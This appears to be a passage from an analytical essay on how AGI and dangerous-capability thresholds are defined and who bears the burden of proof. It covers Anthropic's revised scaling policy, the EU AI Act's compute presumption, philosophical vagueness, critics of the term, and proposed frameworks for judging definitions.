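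Two weeks later the company rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. The rewrite dropped the language that implied a pause. It also moved the most demanding security measures, meant to stop theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

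Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. This leaves the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendation by itself.

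Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It would then wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs.

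Anthropic's reason for these conditions is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Competition raises the probability at which pausing is worthwhile, because a pause does more harm and less good if someone else may build the dangerous system anyway. The argument is sound if competitors would continue, but a company that only wanted to keep selling its models could say the same thing. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

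Anthropic therefore kept precaution where the burden was manageable and made it conditional where the burden was very large. A later decision fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the new policy, saying yes commits the company to measures such as recording all critical AI development work, but not to a pause. A yes based on a forecast is more likely to be a false positive, but it gives people more time to prepare. The decision is what one would expect if milder consequences made Anthropic readier to say yes, but a single case can't show that they did.

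### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act does not use the term AGI either. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since abilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

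A common rule of thumb for language models gives a rough count:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the line. Training one with half as many parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the line.

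Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

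The Commission bears the burden of showing that a model below the line belongs in the class. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, but it has to find that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class.

A model in the class can stay on the market, but its provider has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A false positive therefore takes up staff time and costs the provider money, and the provider may pass some of that cost on to customers. A false negative leaves a dangerous model without these checks, and the public bears most of the risk.

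The experts in the 2024 survey agreed that nobody should use computing power alone to decide that a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20), because it is an imperfect guide to risk. They moderately supported using it to pick out systems for closer examination (0.68), which is roughly what the Act does. Participants from the private sector leaned slightly against even this use (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Self-interest may explain part of the gap, since private companies would bear most of the cost of false positives, but their staff may also know better how weakly computing power is related to ability.

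Counting operations has the advantage that providers can estimate the total before training begins and outsiders can check it. The highest-scoring statement in the survey was that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Tests of ability do worse on this point, and Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement that weaknesses in current tests make ability-based thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

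But a fixed number becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. If a model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024, one with the same abilities would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the line in 2027. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will also train models that cross the line but are far behind the most advanced ones. So false negatives and false positives can both become more common. The Act allows the Commission to change the number, and developers can correct some false positives by contesting the presumption. Correcting a false negative depends on someone noticing the smaller model and making the case that it should be covered.

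### Who has to prove what?

The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive, so where a rule places that burden determines which mistake the rule tends to produce in unclear cases.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is unclear | Mistake the rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 | OpenAI must convince a panel that it has reached AGI | Payments and exclusive rights continue | False negative |
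| Microsoft and OpenAI's terms since April 2026 | Nobody has to show anything | The fixed dates apply | Neither |
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | Anthropic must determine that a model is well below the threshold | Stricter safeguards apply | False positive |
| Anthropic's current policy on the most severe risks | Developers should make a strong argument for safety | Anthropic may still go ahead in most situations | Depends on what competitors do |
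| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | The provider must show that the model poses no systemic risk | Extra duties apply | False positive |
| EU AI Act, below 10²⁵ operations | The Commission must find equivalent abilities or impact | No extra duties apply | False negative |

Anthropic's 2025 rule and the EU's presumption both put the burden of proof on the developer. That is reasonable because the developer knows the model best and can test it most easily, while outsiders would suffer most from a false negative. The AGI clause put the burden on OpenAI for a different reason. OpenAI wanted to change an existing arrangement, and contracts usually stay in force until someone shows that the condition for ending them has been met.

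It also matters who decides whether the developer has met its burden of proof, because the burden is a weak protection if the developer itself decides. The Commission decides under the EU rule, and the panel would have decided under the October 2025 contract. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, asks for one. The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system exceeds a threshold.

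If the required proof of safety is strict enough, precaution becomes a ban. The EU rule and Anthropic's 2025 decision avoided this by requiring extra work and protections when safety couldn't be proven, while the model stayed available. Similarly, the survey participants strongly agreed (1.49) that exceeding a risk threshold should lead the company to examine a system more closely before releasing it, but they were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether it should automatically prevent release, mainly because current estimates of risk are unreliable.

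## Should the yes-or-no question be dropped?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Anthropic's safety policy requires anyone to decide whether a model is an AGI, and the terms Microsoft and OpenAI have announced no longer depend on that decision. Some critics think everyone else should drop the question too. They argue that the term is too vague for a yes-or-no answer, that disputes about it are really about values, or that it mostly serves the companies that use it.

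### A word with no sharp edge

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares reaching AGI to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People may disagree about where the region begins, but a driver in the middle of San Francisco is certainly in it.

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. Varzi (2003) gives the example of baldness in *Vagueness*. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but no exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else. "AGI" has clear cases too. Deep Blue was not an AGI, and a machine that could do everything any person can do would be one by almost any definition based on ability.

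Vague words lead to a famous paradox, which Mahtani (2018) illustrates with grains. A million grains can make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. The same argument applies to AGI. If a system that can do 10,000 ordinary tasks is an AGI, and losing one task never changes the answer, then the system is still an AGI after losing 9,999 tasks, when it can do only one. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but few conclude that there are no heaps.

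The vagueness of the term "artificial general intelligence" is, by itself, a weak reason to drop the question. People mature gradually, but many countries let them vote from their 18th birthday. Lawmakers could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but not 5 or 50. Requiring a system to do 90% of a list of tasks to count as AGI is arbitrary in the same harmless way, because 89% would have worked just as well.

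A bigger problem is that people often mean different things by "AGI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "tall" is relative, since a man of 1.8 metres is tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player. Naming the comparison group removes this ambiguity for "AGI" as it does for "tall". But definitions of AGI also differ in what they measure.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026), she argues that if AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it could meet some definitions years before others. Toner thinks the word worked well when AI was far from meeting any of them, much as "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination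 for someone leaving New York, but that it now misleads people because today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

That is a strong argument against asking whether a system is an AGI without giving a definition, but not against asking whether it meets a particular definition.

### A word people fight over

Some arguments about words never end even though nobody is confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) imagines a bowling championship with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters insist their team plays the game best. They are all talking about the same game, but no general rule can decide between them. Gallie thought people argue about art, democracy and social justice in this way.

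He gave five conditions that define an essentially contested concept:

1. The word credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

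He added two more conditions to distinguish these concepts from ones that are merely confused. All sides must accept the authority of a common original, which he called an exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Bowker (2026) points out in *When I say … essentially contested concept* that many disputed words fail these tests.

"AGI" meets the first five conditions fairly well. Calling a system an AGI credits its makers with an achievement, and people disagree about whether breadth, learning or autonomy matters most. It is less certain that the rival definitions share an exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves the question open. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without reference to people. The rivalry has at least been useful to researchers. Chollet built the first ARC test because he thought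 other researchers were measuring the wrong thing.

If AGI is essentially contested, better test results will not end the argument. Gallie still wanted people to keep using such words. He thought rival uses could be worth keeping when the competition between them improved what people were competing over, though he accepted that the competition could do more harm than good. Rival definitions of AGI can coexist in research, while a contract or law fixes one meaning for its own purposes. People already treat "democracy" this way. Citizens can hold an election without agreeing on what democracy is, as long as the law specifies who may vote and how officials count the votes.

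### A word that serves the people who use it

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions from investors and governments. In their view, most definitions suit the finances or ideology of the people who offer them. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

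Others make similar complaints. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing many debates about AI's effects on society. Milton Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, traces fears of an AGI catastrophe to a set of connected fallacies. He published a version in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, with a title calling AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

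Schmidt's remark shows how people can use a promise about an undefined future system to excuse almost any present harm, because nobody can show that the promise has failed. A definition and a date would let others check it, which is a reason to demand precision from people who use the word.

Someone's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and companies' interests in claims about AGI vary. Aguilera Briones observes that a company can gain from saying AGI is here when it wants investment, and from saying AGI is far away when it wants to avoid regulation. Dropping the word wouldn't remove either motive. Hanna and Bender themselves say that "AI" inspired the same awe until marketers overused it, so companies would probably replace "AGI" with another word.

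The critics are more persuasive about research goals. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites a poll by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 77% of experts prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But people who don't want anyone to build an AGI can still want to know whether a system is one.

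### What can mathematics prove about AGI?

A more radical objection is that "this system is an AGI" has no meaning until the speaker adds more information. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, requires four things: a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. A system must then meet nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation to new tasks, calibration and obedience to constraints. The breadth condition is:

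P(score on a randomly drawn task ≥ pass mark) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the permitted failure rate. If δ is 5%, the system must pass at least 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they come up.

Majumdar proves that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task that the system does well and the other only a task that it does badly. This shows that the distribution matters, but nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality, so the proof doesn't show that two sensible distributions would give different answers about a particular system.

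Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the distribution can overturn a verdict. Suppose δ is 5% and the system fails at least one task. If that task makes up 6% of the new mix, the system no longer meets the breadth condition. But the proof only works when the change is larger than δ, so it doesn't cover arbitrarily small changes. A system that fails 1% of tasks would still meet the condition after any change to up to 4% of the mix, so a tiny change can overturn the verdict only when the system is close to the pass mark.

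Majumdar also proves that no finite set of test results can settle the matter for every possible distribution. Testers can avoid this by choosing the distribution in advance, but close cases still require many tasks. Telling a failure rate of 5.1% from one of 5% takes nearly 200,000 tasks, while a few hundred are enough to tell 2% from 5%.

Majumdar argues that AGI is undecidable, using Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar assumes that every agent and task has a finite description that a computer can simulate, and that some agents are AGIs and others aren't. Under these assumptions, no program could correctly classify all possible agents, so no agent could use such a program to certify itself or its successors.

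This doesn't prevent anyone from reaching a verdict on a given system. No program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. Classifying GPT-6 Astra likewise doesn't require a method that works for every conceivable agent. Evaluators can draw a thousand tasks from an agreed distribution, set a time limit for each, run the system and count its passes. This leaves a small chance of error, which Majumdar's definition of a perfect certifier doesn't allow. If the whole family of tasks is finite and every attempt has a time limit, a program could test any agent on every task, and Rice's theorem would not apply.

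Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors. This is true of forecasts that don't specify what is being predicted, but a forecast of when a system will pass 95% of a published list of tasks makes sense.

### Who should set the definition?

If a verdict needs a definition, someone has to choose one. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for judging how well a definition would work as a public standard. It has five criteria, each scored high, partial or low:

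- Testability: could competent people run the test and agree on the result?
- Generality: does a system have to succeed across varied areas fixed in advance, or on tasks it wasn't prepared for?
- Autonomy: is it clear whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer earns a high score.
- Standard of comparison: is it clear what the system has to match, for instance which people?
- Stability: can people still compare old and new results after someone revises the test?

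Aguilera Briones sorted definitions into five families and scored one example of each.

| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks (a composite written for the exercise) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
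| Levels of ability (DeepMind's grid) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human test profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, scored low on testability and got no other scores because it sets no threshold.

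Aguilera Briones then applied the families to the strong claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the "better than people" family could support the claim, and only if the chosen tasks were accepted as broad enough. The levels, test-profile and learning families did not support it. The economic verdict remained undecided because there was no evidence that AI had replaced labour on a large scale. The claim sounds convincing because a well-educated adult is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require a system to match that adult at all cognitive tasks.

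This is a useful diagnosis of a common argument, but Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that no second person has repeated the procedure to check the scores. Some of the scores would probably change. Chollet's definition gets a high score for testability although it has no pass mark for AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gets a high score for comparison although they never measured how a typical well-educated adult scores. The lowest-scoring family is represented by a definition that nobody proposed in those words. The evidence is also out of date. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but the newest models have nearly solved it.

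The other half of DAF-AGI is an audit, which Aguilera Briones deliberately leaves unscored. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote the definition in its Charter, has money at stake, and can revise the definition internally. Nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets it. ARC Prize discloses its incentives and runs public competitions, but it still designs the tasks. The expert panel in Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 contract would have provided an outside check, but the public couldn't read the whole contract or appeal a decision.

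The audit also covers safety thresholds that don't mention AGI. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes a record of changes to its policy and says it wants independent review. The people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in certifying or revising either company's thresholds.

Most governments use definitions written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones cites an index of 19 Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of its investment in AI. Such countries can hardly write every standard themselves, and shared standards make it easier to compare systems and apply protections across borders. Aguilera Briones proposes that these countries should be able to examine an imported definition, object to it and refuse a revision, which requires expertise but not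 large data centres. Giving this role to an unaccountable ministry at home would only change who controls the definition. Aguilera Briones acknowledges a professional interest in this conclusion, which continues a wider research programme.

That answer makes sense for public rules, where a company's definition can affect millions of people who never agreed to it. Two companies writing a private contract can choose any definition they like, as long as they bear the consequences themselves.

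### What the replacements lose

People who want to drop the yes-or-no question usually propose replacing it with graded levels, ability profiles or separate thresholds for each danger, but each of these loses something.

| Replacement | What it does better | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Shows progress and avoids a single all-or-nothing line | One overall rating hides a jagged profile, and each boundary needs its own pass mark |
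| Ability profiles | Show where a system is strong or weak | Someone still has to turn ten results into a decision |
| A threshold for each danger | Links each precaution to the ability that makes it necessary | Misses dangers nobody listed, and those that come from combining abilities |

A scale of levels is still vague at its boundaries, and one with five levels above zero has five boundaries, while a yes-or-no definition has one. A profile of ten results is more informative, but a regulator with no rule for using them may decide by instinct.

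Separate thresholds are the best of the three for choosing safeguards, but they still require a yes-or-no answer for each danger. They also make false alarms more likely. If a company tests for ten dangers, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, a harmless model has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Separate thresholds can also miss dangers that come from breadth. A long-running fraud, for example, takes persuasive writing, some programming and weeks of sustained work. A system could fall below the threshold for each of these and still be able to run the fraud.

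Toner suggests that people name the specific event they have in mind. Someone who expects AI to change the world suddenly could talk about fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration. These terms are clearer than "AGI" because they separate consequences that may arrive years apart, though "as adaptable as people" would need its own test. She thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful term for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is distant enough. A reply posted under the same title on the forum LessWrong casts doubt on this, because AI may already be close to superintelligence in some areas, in which case the term will soon have the same problem as "AGI".

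### What a single word is good for

The best reply to the critics is that people need a short word for a big change. Cotra agrees that researchers should set out clearer milestones, but in a passage Toner quotes, she has warned that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" "make people's eyes glaze over". Voters can discuss whether they want machines that can do most of what people do, but few will follow a debate about ten ability scores.

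How precise the word has to be depends on its purpose, as Aguilera Briones notes. A word that only helps people find a common subject can be vague. Forecasters need something they can measure and connect to trends. A contract or a law needs a rule that can settle a particular case.

For the public, then, "AGI" can work as the name of a subject, like "climate change". People can tell from it roughly what a debate is about, though not whether a given system qualifies. But they may think they agree when they don't. In Toner's example, one person uses the word for a model that already exists, another for AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third for a conscious copy of the human brain. All three could support "preparing for AGI" and want completely different preparations.

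The term "AGI" is less helpful to forecasters, because the dates they predict depend so heavily on its exact definition. But a shared definition that stays the same from year to year, even if it isn't the best one, lets them see whether expectations are changing. Changing it every time someone finds a flaw would make old forecasts useless for comparison.

Lawmakers can put "AGI" in a bill's title to show colleagues and voters what the bill is about, and use the text to specify the tasks, the comparison group, the pass mark and who decides. A court would then apply the definition in the text, whatever "AGI" meant to the people who voted for the bill.
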